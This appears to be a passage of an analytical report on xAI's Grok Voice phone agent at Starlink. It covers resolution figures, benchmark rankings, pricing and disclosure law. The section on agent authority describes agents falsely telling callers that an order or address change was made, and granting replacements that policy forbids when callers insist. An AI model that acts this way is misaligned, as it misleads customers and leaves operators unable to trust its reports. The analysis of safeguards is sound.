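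The older hotline stayed open under separate numbers, which *How to Contact Starlink Customer Service* (Rivera, 2026) listed alongside the Grok line in May. Customers could also submit an online ticket, which usually brought a reply within a few days, though some reported waits of up to three weeks. An AI that answers immediately is a big improvement on a three-week wait, even if it fails three callers in ten, but its advantage over a person on a 24-hour hotline is less obvious.

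### The company's figures by date

| Date in 2026 | Calls | Share settled without a human | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Not given | 70% of support enquiries | 20% of enquiries end in a purchase |
| July, version 2.0 | Not given | "Significant increase", no number | "Significant increase", no number |
| 19 August, headline figures | 15,000 on a weekday | 60% | 3,000 orders a week |
| 19 August, main text | About 20,000 on a weekday, 10,000 at weekends | About 70% | 24.5% on the English line, a few thousand orders a week |
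| 24 August | Over 15,000 a day | Not given | Over 3,000 orders a week, by voice and chat |
| 14 October | About 20,000 a day | About 70% | A quarter of sales calls end in a purchase |

The two rows for August 19 come from the same page. xAI doesn't explain why the headline figures on that page are lower than those in the text below them. The headline figures may be older, or they may cover a different set of calls.

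Five days later, the company wrote on X that Starlink used Grok Voice to "resolve" over 15,000 calls a day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026) reproduces the post. The company probably meant "answer", because resolving 15,000 out of 20,000 calls would be a rate of 75%, higher than any xAI has published. Benzinga (2026) also read it that way, reporting that the system "handles" that many calls. If 15,000 was the total number of calls, a resolution rate of 60% to 70% would mean that the agent resolved only 9,000 to 10,500 of them.

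Only the April figures are of much use for judging Think Fast 1.0, and even they cover calls made before its release, some of which an earlier model may have taken. The support figure may also cover only a few weeks of calls, since Tech Newsday was still describing the support line as new on 15 April. By the time of the August case study, xAI had scheduled version 2.0 to become its default model. The October figures came out with version 3.0, so they probably measure version 2.0's work.

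### How many callers want to buy?

xAI hasn't published how the calls divide between sales and support, but the number of orders allows an estimate. At April's conversion rate of 20%, 3,000 orders a week would take 15,000 sales enquiries (3,000 ÷ 0.2). With 15,000 calls a day, or 105,000 a week, one caller in seven would be ringing to buy.

The longer set of August figures gives a lower share of sales calls. Five weekdays with 20,000 calls each and two weekend days with 10,000 each make 120,000 calls a week. At a conversion rate of 24.5%, 3,000 orders would take about 12,200 sales calls, or about one call in ten.

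Both estimates assume that every order came by phone, but xAI's post counts orders "across voice calls and chat". If a third of the 3,000 came through chat, only about one call in fifteen would be a sales call. The exact share is uncertain because xAI gives only a rough number of orders. Still, most people who call the line seem to want support, so the resolution rate affects many more callers than the conversion rate.

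Grok's sales are also a small part of Starlink's growth. Starlink gained 4.6 million customers in 2025, or about 88,000 a week. At that pace, 3,000 orders would be about 3% of a week's new customers, even if every order came from a new customer.

The number of callers the agent doesn't help is larger. If it resolves 70% of 20,000 calls, the other 6,000 still need a person that day. At ten minutes each, those calls would take 1,000 hours of staff time. At the 60% resolution rate in August's headline figures, 8,000 calls would need a person.

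Those totals apply the resolution rate to every call, as 杨亮 does when reporting the October announcement. In April, xAI applied it only to support enquiries. On that basis, if nine in ten calls are about support, 5,400 support callers a day would still need a person.

### What counts as resolved?

In April, xAI wrote that the agent resolved 70% of support enquiries "with no human in the loop". In July and August, the company used another term, "containment". In call centres, a contained call is usually one that ends without a transfer to a human agent. Containment is easy to measure, but a contained call may leave the customer's problem unsolved.

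Suppose a customer's Starlink dish stops working. He calls on Monday, restarts the dish twice and hangs up in frustration. The same thing happens on Tuesday. On Wednesday he insists on speaking to a person, who finds the fault. Two of his three calls never reached a person, so the containment rate for his calls is 67%, although the voice agent never solved his problem.

xAI doesn't say how it counts callers who hang up or ring again. It also doesn't say how it counts callbacks. The assistant can arrange for a person to ring the customer later, and when Tech Newsday described a test of this, a human agent followed up within minutes. The customer got help, but if xAI counts only transfers during the call, that call was contained.

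An agent can also complete every step of a support call and still get the answer wrong. DishyTech's *Starlink in 2026* (2026), a review by a customer of more than five years, reports that when the router in an older "V3" kit fails, Starlink's AI assistant orders a newer one that doesn't work with the kit, since Starlink no longer makes the original. According to the review, this has gone on for more than eight months and has left customers offline for days or even weeks.

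DishyTech reports this mistake in online tickets, but says the same assistant also answers the phone. If it made the mistake on a call, the caller would hang up expecting a working router, and the call could easily count as resolved. The fault may lie in the assistant's instructions or the list of parts it can order, rather than in the model. A rule in the ordering software that blocked incompatible routers could prevent the mistake.

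A better measure would count a problem as solved only if the customer didn't contact Starlink about it again within, say, a week. For connection faults, Starlink could also check telemetry to see whether the equipment was back online.

### What would have happened without Grok?

Neither xAI nor Starlink gives a resolution rate for human agents. A voice agent that solves 70% of problems would be an improvement if Starlink's staff solve 60% of similar ones, but worse for callers if they solve 90%, although it may still be worth having for its speed.

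Comparing the agent's resolution rate with that of the staff who take over its unresolved calls would be unfair to the staff. When an AI handles the simple calls, staff get mostly hard ones, so their resolution rate could fall even though they work as well as before.

The conversion rate depends heavily on who calls. Someone who looks up and calls Starlink's number has probably already thought about buying. xAI describes many of the callers as "older, rural, and phone-native", and people in rural areas often have few other ways to get fast internet. Some callers may prefer to order by phone, whether a person or an AI answers.

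The conversion rate also depends on the offer. When Grok started taking orders, Starlink was giving new residential customers in parts of the United States free equipment and installation, according to Tesla North. By November it was offering new customers in some areas 30% to 50% off, according to Tech Times UK's *Starlink Users Turn to Elon Musk's Grok AI to Fight Rising Bills* (2026). Better offers alone could have raised the conversion rate from 20% to 25%, and so could a better model.

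A conversion rate also doesn't show how many sales the agent added. If 25 of every 100 sales callers buy, but 20 of those 25 would otherwise have ordered on the website, Grok has added five sales. Some customers may also cancel. DishyTech reports that most home customers now borrow their equipment for free and can return it if they cancel, so ordering commits them to little.

### How a controlled comparison would work

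Starlink could answer most of these questions by sending callers at random to Grok or to a person. With enough calls, both groups would have about the same mix of callers with simple faults, callers with difficult faults and eager buyers, and both would hear the same offers. Starlink would have to count each caller in the group they were first assigned to, even if they hung up or asked for a transfer. Otherwise, Grok's results would improve whenever a difficult caller gave up on it.

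A week later, Starlink would count the customers in each group whose problem was solved. For sales, it could count the subscriptions still active after three months. The comparison should also include time spent waiting for a person, since an immediate answer is one of the agent's main advantages.

For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, Starlink would need about 1,300 calls in each group. At 20,000 calls a day, it receives enough calls for both groups in a few hours.

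xAI has run a randomised comparison on the Starlink line, but apparently between two versions of Grok. Before it made version 2.0 the default, it ran an A/B test, in which a company divides its live traffic between two versions of a product. xAI reported a "significant increase" in both sales conversion and support containment. It gave no rates, and it didn't say how many calls the test included or how long it ran.

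A/B testing is a good way to find out whether version 2.0 did better than its predecessor, which was presumably Think Fast 1.0. But it can't show whether either did better than a person, and without numbers the size of the gain is unknown. If "significant" has its statistical meaning, the gain could be tiny. Suppose xAI had divided a week's 120,000 calls equally between the versions, and each contained about 70%. The standard error of the difference would be

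√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60,000) ≈ 0.0026, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

A gain of just over half a point would then be statistically significant. xAI may instead have meant simply that the increase was large.

### Why was the rate still about 70% in October?

xAI gave a resolution rate of 70% in April and about 70% in October, although it reported the significant increase in between. Rounding could explain this if the increase was small. A rise from 69% to 71% would be real and worth having, but both figures round to 70%.

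Alternatively, the rate may have fallen after April and then recovered. As the line grew, it may have attracted harder calls, or calls in languages the agent handled less well. The 60% in August's headline figures could date from before the switch to version 2.0, and the 70% on the same page from after it. This would fit all the published figures, but xAI doesn't date either number.

The measure may also have changed. The April figure covers support enquiries, while the October one appears to cover all calls. A call from someone who asks about prices and hangs up without buying might count as resolved in the October figure but wouldn't have been included in the April one. The company may also have reused a round number.

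Version 2.0 may have been an improvement even though the rate didn't change, because the calls in April and October may have differed. An A/B test compares two versions over the same period, with the same mix of calls. If xAI ran its test properly, the result is better evidence about version 2.0 than the two round numbers are.

### What customers report

SpaceX owns both xAI and Starlink, so Starlink is less free than an unrelated customer to complain publicly or switch to a competitor. In the case study, Starlink's director of customer experience, Jeff Honeywell, praises Grok Voice for "seamless, real-time support" but gives no figures. xAI cites no outside audit. The number of calls is probably its most reliable claim, because it depends least on how the company defines success.

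Accounts from customers are more independent, but most concern Grok's text chat. DishyTech's reviewer complains that the assistant confidently gives wrong information, but says support has improved overall. When the reviewer couldn't change the service plan on a new kit, a few minutes with the chatbot didn't help, but the reviewer got it fixed within 24 hours through an online ticket. A couple of years earlier, the reviewer writes, a reply might have taken days or even a week.

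Other customers have reported getting discounts or credit from the chatbot. Tech Times UK reported in November that PCMag's Jon Martindale asked it why new customers got discounts and suggested he might cancel and sign up again under his wife's name. It took £24 off his £80 monthly bill. A Reddit user reported that Grok cut a monthly charge from $55 to $38.50 after they pointed out the price at a neighbour's address. A Facebook user claimed to have received a $250 credit.

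Martindale and the Reddit user both got 30% off, the lower end of the range Starlink was offering new customers, so Grok may have been applying an approved offer rather than inventing a price. A resolution rate doesn't account for the cost of such discounts. An agent could score very well by giving £24 a month off to everyone who complained, which would come to £288 a year per customer if the discount lasted. That could also be good business if the customers would otherwise have left.

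Complaints to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, describe Starlink's customer service before Grok answered the phone. Fast Company's *We obtained nearly 1,000 complaints about SpaceX’s Starlink. Here’s what they reveal* (2026), published on 29 April, draws on more than 900 complaints that the FCC received over five years. About 36% contain the word "support" and 28% the word "ticket", according to Telecompetitor's *FCC documents reveal top Starlink complaints*. Many customers said they received only automated replies and couldn't reach a person by phone.

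One family in Vermont spent five days without internet after their router failed. Activating the replacement required a security check, which they couldn't complete without an internet connection. A phone agent could help people in this position because they can call it when they can't reach the app or website. According to Tech Newsday, callers to the Grok line also no longer have to verify a phone number linked to their account before they get help. But the family would still have been stuck unless the agent could activate the router or they reached a person who could.

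Few dissatisfied customers write to a regulator, so the complaints can't show how common these problems were among Starlink's more than 9 million customers. Nearly all the complaints probably predate the phone agent, but they could still serve as a baseline. If Grok is resolving as many problems as xAI says, the number of complaints per customer about unreachable support should fall.

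## How does it compare on price and overall quality with rivals and successors?

In June 2026, Think Fast 1.0 ranked second on Artificial Analysis' combined index of speech-to-speech models. It was 1.5 points behind OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and cost about a quarter less to run. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 scored much higher but cost 60% more per minute. By late November, Artificial Analysis had dropped Think Fast 1.0 from its leaderboard.

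### First on one measure, second overall

Artificial Analysis launched its Speech to Speech Index on 23 June. At first the index was a plain average of three scores: Big Bench Audio for spoken reasoning, τ-voice for completed customer-service tasks, and part of Full Duplex Bench for conversational timing.

Full Duplex Bench checks whether a model stays quiet while the speaker pauses, takes its turn when the speaker has finished, responds to an interruption and keeps talking through an "mm-hmm". The score for each is the percentage of samples in which the model does the right thing.

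| Model | Reasoning | Timing | τ-voice | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 96.6% | 95.3% | 39.8% | 77.2% |
| Think Fast 1.0 | 97.1% | 77.8% | 52.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4% | 95.7% | 38.8% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 96.6% | 74.3% | 37.7% | 69.5% |

Think Fast 1.0 beat GPT-Realtime-2 by 0.5 points on reasoning and 12.3 on τ-voice, but trailed it by 17.5 on timing. That put it 4.7 points behind in total, or about a point and a half on average across the three tests. Around this time, xAI's product page, *Grok Voice*, advertised first place on τ-voice, which was true, although the model was second overall.

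The lead on reasoning was only five questions in 1,000, and it held only among models with scores on all three tests, which the index requires. Step-Audio R1.1 had scored 97.6% on Big Bench Audio in May, as *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported, but it had no τ-voice score.

The index weights its three tests equally, but a company that cares most about finished tasks could reasonably give τ-voice more weight. Think Fast 1.0 would have come first if τ-voice counted for more than about 41% of the index and the other two tests shared the rest equally. OpenAI's lead could also be due to chance, since random error in τ-voice alone can shift the gap between two models' index scores by about 1.6 points.

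Timing was the model's clear weakness. Its timing score was only six points above the 71.6% of its predecessor, which often talked over callers in Sierra's τ-voice study.

A later edition of the leaderboard also gives the predecessor's score in the independent τ-voice run: 27.4%, 11 points below the figure on xAI's launch chart. Both xAI models therefore scored much lower in that run than on xAI's chart, while OpenAI's did not. This makes it more likely that the cause was something the two xAI models share, such as trouble with certain voices or settings.

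### Version 2.0 and a Qwen model

Version 2.0, released on 29 July, scored 82.9% on the index, 7.2 points more than Think Fast 1.0. About four fifths of the gain came from the timing score, which rose from 77.8% to 95.1%, while the reasoning score hardly changed.

xAI says it used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to bring the model closer to the patterns of human conversation. The new version speaks in shorter sentences and asks one question at a time. xAI also reported a 1.4-fold improvement in transcription accuracy over Think Fast 1.0, measured on thousands of short phrases in 24 languages.

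Version 2.0 had the highest overall score in xAI's launch table, which included one OpenAI model and one Google model, but it was second on the full index. *马斯克发Grok新模型！登智能体测评榜首，比OpenAI家便宜一半* (江, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, put Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus first with 84.1%.

### Human callers change the index

In August, Artificial Analysis changed the formula twice. It first added votes from human callers in its Speech Agent Arena, who choose between two unnamed agents. It then replaced Full Duplex Bench with the Arena's task success rate. Since then, reasoning, τ-voice, caller preference and task success have each counted for a quarter.

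The Arena has 35 scenarios. In 15 of them, the agent needs tools, for example to book a dental check-up or to order two pizzas and a side for under $45. An AI judge discards conversations in which the participant strayed from the task, then checks whether the agent made the right final tool call with the right details.

Preference votes produce an Elo rating, a system best known from chess, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1,000. A difference in ratings translates into the share of comparisons a model should win. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* in September, Think Fast 1.0 was 15th of 21 entries with a rating of 839, and the leader, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting, had 1,046. Participants would be expected to prefer Think Fast 1.0 to that model in

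1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1,046 − 839) ÷ 400)) ≈ 23% of comparisons.

Its task success rate was more surprising:

| Agent | Task success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 94.7% | 91.5–96.8% |
| ElevenLabs Agents (chained) | 90.5% | 86.7–93.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 89.8% | 85.7–92.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85.1% | 80.8–88.6% |
| Think Fast 1.0 | 80.7% | 75.8–84.8% |

Think Fast 1.0 led these OpenAI models on τ-voice, where a program plays the caller. With human callers it did worse than GPT-Realtime-2, and the intervals don't overlap. Artificial Analysis doesn't give a reason, but the difference in tasks may explain some of this. τ-voice tests long requests governed by a detailed policy, whereas ordering a pizza takes few steps, so a strong reasoner has less of an advantage. People may also cope worse than a simulated caller when an agent mistimes its replies. The result weakens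 the case that Think Fast 1.0 was the best model of its time at completing tasks by phone.

To include preference in the index, Artificial Analysis converts each model's Elo rating into the percentage of comparisons it should win against an imaginary opponent rated 800. It uses the rating from when the model first qualified for publication, which gives Think Fast 1.0 about 65. Averaging this with the model's scores of 97.1 for reasoning, 52.1 for τ-voice and 80.7 for task success gives 73.7, its score in the mid-November edition of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

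The same change lowered version 2.0 from 82.9 to 81.3. Qwen's model fell from 84.1 to 69.5, below Think Fast 1.0, because participants seldom preferred it. GPT-Realtime-2 dropped to 73.6, a tenth of a point below Think Fast 1.0, because its excellent timing no longer counted toward its score. The same model's old and new index scores can therefore differ by many points.

### Version 3.0 and the position in December

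Riley reported that version 3.0 ranked first at its launch on 14 October with 86.9, ahead of GPT-Live-1 with 83.2 and Gemini 3.8 Live with 82.6. When all three Grok versions are scored with the same formula, version 3.0 leads version 2.0 by 5.6 points and Think Fast 1.0 by 13.2. It is only 4 points above version 2.0's launch score, which was calculated with a different formula. Version 3.0 also did better on ServiceNow's EVA-Bench, with 74% accuracy against 59% for Think Fast 1.0 in July.

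| Date in 2026 | Think Fast 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 75.7 (2nd) | – | – | GPT-Realtime-2 (High), 77.2 |
| Late July | 75.7 | 82.9 (2nd) | – | Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, 84.1 |
| *Formula changed in August* | | | | |
| Mid-November | 73.7 (10th) | 81.3 (5th) | 86.9 (2nd) | Phonic 1 (High), 87.1 |
| *τ-voice replaced in December* | | | | |
| Early December | Not listed | Not listed | 85.5 (3rd) | Phonic 1.1 (High), 90.1 |

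According to Artificial Analysis's version history, the December change replaced the original τ-voice with τ-Voice 2.0. The index used the original test until then, so version 3.0's τ-voice score of 71.6% came from that test and is a real gain of nearly 20 points over Think Fast 1.0's 52.1%.

Version 3.0's index score fell by 1.4 points in December. Its reasoning and task success scores stayed the same and its preference rating barely moved, so its result on the harder τ-Voice 2.0 test probably accounts for most of the drop. In the December table from Artificial Analysis, two models from Phonic ranked above it, and Google's new Gemini 4 Live was less than a point behind.

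### What a call costs

Think Fast 1.0 cost $0.05 a minute, or $3.00 an hour, the same rate as xAI's December 2025 service. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 cost $0.08 a minute, or $4.80 an hour.

OpenAI charges for GPT-Realtime-2 by the token, so its cost depends on how much the agent says and how long it reasons. To compare the two kinds of pricing, Artificial Analysis runs 40 questions from Big Bench Audio and divides the total bill by the length of the recorded questions. The table lists those costs alongside the mid-November index scores.

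| Model | Cost per hour of input audio | Index, mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.84 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | $1.75 | 72.0 |
| Think Fast 1.0 | $3.00 | 73.7 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | $4.14 | 73.6 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | $4.20 | 87.1 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | $4.80 | 81.3 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $4.80 | 86.9 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | $10.75 | 75.2 |

In June, Think Fast 1.0 was good value because the only model above it on the index cost 38% more. By November, Gemini 3.8 Live scored slightly higher at less than a third of the cost, although it completed only 30% of the τ-voice tasks.

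An hour on the phone differs from an hour of spoken questions. Artificial Analysis also lists GPT-Realtime-2's basic audio rates as $1.15 per hour of listening and $4.61 per hour of speaking. If the caller and the agent each talked for half of a 5.6-minute call, the audio would cost about $0.27, plus OpenAI's charges for reasoning and text.

A 5.6-minute call, Think Fast 1.0's average in the independent τ-voice run, would cost $0.28 at $0.05 per minute. If the agent resolved 70% of calls, the rate xAI reports for Starlink, each resolved call would cost $0.28 ÷ 0.7 = $0.40. This estimate is rough because it combines the length of simulated calls with the resolution rate of real ones. At the simulated calls' 52.1% success rate, each completed task would cost $0.54.

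Calls can also last much longer. Think Fast 1.0 averaged 24.7 minutes per call in the multilingual version of the benchmark, and a call of that length would cost $1.24. A low price per minute saves less money if the agent takes about twice as many minutes as its rivals.

Telephone charges are extra. A phone number from xAI added $0.01 a minute, according to *Grok Voice Agent Builder pricing* (Kharisma, 2026), a post on the software vendor eesel AI's blog. This raises the cost in the example to about $0.34 a call, or $0.48 per resolved call.

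The staff who take over when the agent fails usually cost more than the agent itself. Suppose each follow-up costs a company $5. For 1,000 calls, Think Fast 1.0 would cost $280, and follow-ups on the 300 calls it didn't resolve would cost $1,500. At the newer version's rate, the same calls would cost $448, which is $168 more. The company would recover the difference if the newer version resolved 34 more calls, a rise from 70% to 73.4%, or if it shortened the average call from 5.6 minutes to 3.5.

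### A price rise through an alias

xAI switched many customers to the more expensive model automatically. On 29 July, it announced that the alias "grok-voice-latest", which then pointed to Think Fast 1.0, would move to version 2.0 on 5 August and that customers didn't need to do anything. By 12 August, xAI's documentation listed the alias as pointing to the new version, according to a log kept by Tech Dev Notes.

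xAI published the new price in the same announcement but didn't compare it with the old one. eesel AI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 pricing* (2026) worked out the increase as 60%. A company with 100,000 minutes of calls a month would have seen its bill rise from $5,000 to $8,000 without changing a line of code. To avoid this, it had to replace the alias with the exact name "grok-voice-think-fast-1.0" within the week.

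The alias also changed how customers' agents behaved. xAI expected version 2.0 to do better in "almost all use cases" with the same instructions, and the test results make that plausible. But companies that had tested their agents on Think Fast 1.0 were now running them on a model they might never have tried.

SpaceXSI deprecated version 2.0 eleven weeks after launching it, on the same day it released version 3.0, so customers had no notice period. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* show that the price stayed the same. Specifying an exact model name gives a company time to test a replacement, but only while the developer keeps the old model running.

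### Can anyone still use Think Fast 1.0?

Think Fast 1.0 was probably still available at least until late October, though xAI no longer documents it. In late November, the model table in xAI's developer guide, *Speech to Speech*, listed only the alias, version 3.0 and the deprecated version 2.0. SpaceXSI's release notes, last updated on 13 November, list the retirement of several other models but no shutdown date for Think Fast 1.0.

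Vercel, which gives developers access to many firms' AI models through one service, was still offering xAI's Think Fast 1.0 in late October. It charged the original $3.00 per session hour plus $0.004 for each message from the customer's program, and capped sessions at 25 minutes.

xAI sometimes keeps an old model's name working but redirects requests to another model. It did this when it retired several text models in May, according to its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, and the replacement, Grok 4.3, had a different price. In October it also redirected requests for its first transcription model to the second. xAI hasn't announced a redirect for Think Fast 1.0, but customers who still request it by name should check whether they are billed $0.05 or $0.08 a minute.

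## What can go wrong when it has authority to act, and what must callers be told?

According to xAI's launch post, Starlink's phone agent autonomously "issues hardware replacements, and grants service credits", which the company counts among its "high-stakes decisions". The agent can therefore send hardware or grant a credit based on a caller's account before any employee reviews it.

With these powers, the agent can make three kinds of serious mistake. It can act for someone who has no right to the account, grant something company policy forbids, or tell the caller it has done something when it hasn't.

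### One replacement request

Suppose Ann Hall rings because her router has died. Before the agent can test her equipment or send a replacement, it has to find her account and confirm that she may use it. Her name and address can identify the account, but they don't prove who she is, because her relatives and neighbours know them too. The agent can also open the wrong account even when the caller is honest. In *DuplexWorld*, Think Fast 1.0 got about one word in seven wrong when callers gave their credentials. If it opens the account of another customer called Hall, it may test his working equipment and tell Ann that nothing is wrong.

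The agent must then decide whether she qualifies for a new router. Suppose the policy allows a free replacement only when diagnostics find a fault, and they find none. The agent should keep troubleshooting or transfer her to a person, but if she insists, it may order a router anyway. Think Fast 1.0 passed only 45% of the *DuplexWorld* calls in which the agent had to refuse a request. The policy can also be wrong, which may explain the incompatible routers that DishyTech reported.

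Finally, the agent tells her that it has placed the order and that the router is on its way. If the ordering software returned an error, or the model never called it, she will wait for a router that was never ordered. Google's model made this kind of mistake in the jigsaw call, when it announced an address change that it hadn't made.

Callers can't easily check such a statement. Tech Times UK reports that after Starlink's text chatbot gave Jon Martindale his £24 discount, he checked again and the chatbot confirmed it was still in place. That confirmation is only as reliable as the billing record behind it, and his next bill would be better evidence.

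A company is likely to notice some of these mistakes sooner than others. Account holders complain about orders they didn't place, and unauthorised credits show up in the accounts. A false report costs the company nothing at first, and the call may even count as resolved, so the company may not learn of the mistake until the customer calls again.

### Safeguards and their costs

A company can write its rules into the agent's instructions, but models don't always follow them. A rule in the ordering software is more dependable because it applies regardless of the model's output.

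An identity check can work the same way. The company's software sends a one-time code to the phone number or app registered to the account, the caller types it on the keypad, and the software unlocks the replacement tool if the code matches. The model doesn't have to hear the code or judge whether the caller sounds honest. If this took 30 seconds on each of 20,000 calls a day, it would add 10,000 minutes, or $500 at Think Fast 1.0's price. It would be a bigger problem for customers who can't receive the code, like the Vermont family who needed a working connection to pass a security check. If the software required the code only before an action, callers who just have a question wouldn't need one.

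The Grok line helps callers without first verifying a phone number, which makes sense because it also takes sales calls and new customers have no account. But Tech Newsday's report on the line doesn't describe what the agent checks before it ships a part or grants a credit.

Spending limits cap the cost of each mistake but don't prevent mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly grants a credit on 1% of 20,000 daily calls. The company could lose up to $50,000 a day with a limit of $250 per credit, or up to $6,000 with a limit of $30. But with the lower limit, customers who are owed more than $30 have to wait for an employee.

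Asking the caller to confirm before an irreversible step helps catch mishearing but does little against impersonation, because an impostor will also say yes. Shipping only to the address on file gives some protection against impostors if changing that address requires a stronger check.

Logs help most with false reports by the agent. If the company records every tool call and its result, a program can flag calls in which the agent claimed to have placed an order that doesn't appear in the log. The ordering system can also text the caller an order number, so she doesn't have to rely on what the agent said. But the company then has to store and protect more personal data.

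A company can also have an employee approve each action. If 1,000 callers a day needed a replacement and each approval took two minutes, that would take about 33 hours of staff time a day. Most companies would probably require approval only for expensive or unusual requests.

The table shows what public sources describe for Starlink's Grok line.

| Safeguard | Public description |
|---|---|
| Identity check before an action | None found |
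| Spending limit | None found |
| Confirmation | The agent confirms the address on file before shipping, according to xAI's case study |
| Logs and review | None found |
| Access to a person | Callers can schedule a callback from a human agent |

Starlink may well have other safeguards. Companies have good reason to keep the details of fraud checks private, but they could disclose that a limit or audit exists without helping anyone get around it.

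The developer has described a more cautious approach with a different product, Grok Bot, an AI assistant that works in other software (SpaceXSI, 2026). When the company introduced Grok Bot to its own customer support, it at first limited the assistant to internal notes and required human approval for every "write action", meaning any step that changes something. As the results improved, it added traces (step-by-step records) and evaluations to every run. It is unclear whether the Starlink agent went through similar stages.

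eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* lists identity, audit trails, approval thresholds and recovery from incorrect actions, among other points, which suggest what a company should ask about before giving any agent such powers. Recovery is easy to overlook, and some actions are harder to reverse than others. A company can reverse a credit with one entry but has only a short time to stop a parcel.

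OpenAI avoids most of these risks on its own phone line by giving the agent almost no authority. According to OpenAI's *AI phone support*, the agent answers general questions but can't submit a request, start an account review or connect the caller to a person. It therefore can't ship anything to the wrong address. Callers could still think it had filed a report, and the page warns them not to assume so. But a caller who needs something done has to start again through another channel.

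### What the developers disclosed about safety

AI developers often publish a model card or system card describing a model's safety tests and their results. A search found none for Think Fast 1.0, and the launch post contains no safety evaluation.

xAI did publish a card for a text model about two weeks before the voice launch. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control. It also assesses whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks, or with harmful manipulation. Those results can't simply be applied to Think Fast 1.0, because xAI hasn't said how the two models are related. A phone agent also has problems that a text model doesn't, such as misheard names.

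xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), dated the day version 2.0 was released, reports that the model's training data includes more than a million hours of audio. The sources include public speech, social media clips, recordings by contractors and users' own interactions with the model. xAI says it filtered the data for quality and safety, but the summary contains no test results and no information on whether the recordings include calls to companies that use Grok Voice, such as Starlink.

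OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-Live. In its launch post, OpenAI says it tested the model with audio in areas including self-harm, psychosis, emotional reliance on AI, violence and sexual content. Internal experts also looked for risks specific to voice. While the model is speaking, a separate safeguard can steer it towards a safer response or end the conversation.

The GPT-Live system card compares the new models with those behind ChatGPT's previous voice mode. OpenAI built the tests around cases that the older models had handled imperfectly, and it warns that the results don't reflect failure rates in real use. The results are therefore useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another, but not for estimating how often a caller will get a harmful answer.

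The areas listed in the launch post suit a consumer product that people talk to about their lives. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds would need to test other things, such as how often it opens the wrong account or grants a forbidden request. The customer-service benchmarks come closer to measuring this than OpenAI's safety tests do, although they weren't designed as safety evaluations and few of their simulated callers try to cheat.

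### What European law requires

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of interactive AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already in use.

The European Union's Official Journal published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nine days before that date. The law caused some confusion about deadlines because it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It didn't postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, as the law firm Goodwin's alert *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out.

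The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend that phone calls open with a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone isn't enough, and neither is a notice in the terms and conditions. Calling the agent an "assistant" without mentioning AI is too vague. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

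One statement at the start is enough for most conversations. But the Commission thinks reminders will probably be needed in riskier situations, such as complaints handling and conversations with elderly people. That could matter for an agent like Starlink's, since xAI describes many of the line's callers as older. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

The Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. Fewer phone agents will qualify for it as synthetic voices improve. The duty also doesn't cover an employee who talks to the customer and uses AI only for background help.

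An internet company that builds a phone agent on xAI's model and runs it under its own name would normally be the responsible provider, because Article 50 applies to the finished system and not explicitly to the underlying model. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

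Other parts of Article 50 may apply to a voice agent. Providers must mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it, and systems released before August had until 2 December to comply. OpenAI began adding such a watermark to GPT-Live's audio in July. Callers can't hear the mark, so it doesn't replace the spoken statement. A company that uses an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. This rule could affect agents that detect frustration in a caller's voice, a feature LiveKit advertises.

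Starlink's phone agent tells callers that it is an AI. In April, Tech Newsday quoted its greeting as "Hi there, I'm an AI assistant powered by Grok," which is close to the Commission's example. The EU rule may not apply to this line, because 1-888 is a North American prefix and incidental use from Europe doesn't by itself trigger the duty. It would apply if Starlink offered the agent to customers in the EU.

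### What American law requires

American rules vary by state. Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. A Maine law passed in 2025 requires a clear notice when an AI chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Starlink's greeting would probably satisfy both laws.

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would require companies nationwide to disclose their use of AI at the start of a customer-service contact. Customers could ask for an immediate transfer to a human in the United States. Companies would have to certify their compliance each year to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Senator Gallego's office summarises the bill in *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025).

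That right to a transfer would require Starlink to do more than it does in its greeting. A scheduled callback isn't an immediate transfer, even if it comes within minutes. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it is enacted, its requirements would take effect a year later.

The Federal Communications Commission has also proposed rules for call centres. Its announcement of 26 March (FCC, 2026) mostly concerns where call centres are and how well their workers speak English. For example, companies might have to disclose a call centre's location or transfer callers to the United States on request. The ideas listed in the announcement don't include a duty to disclose the use of AI.

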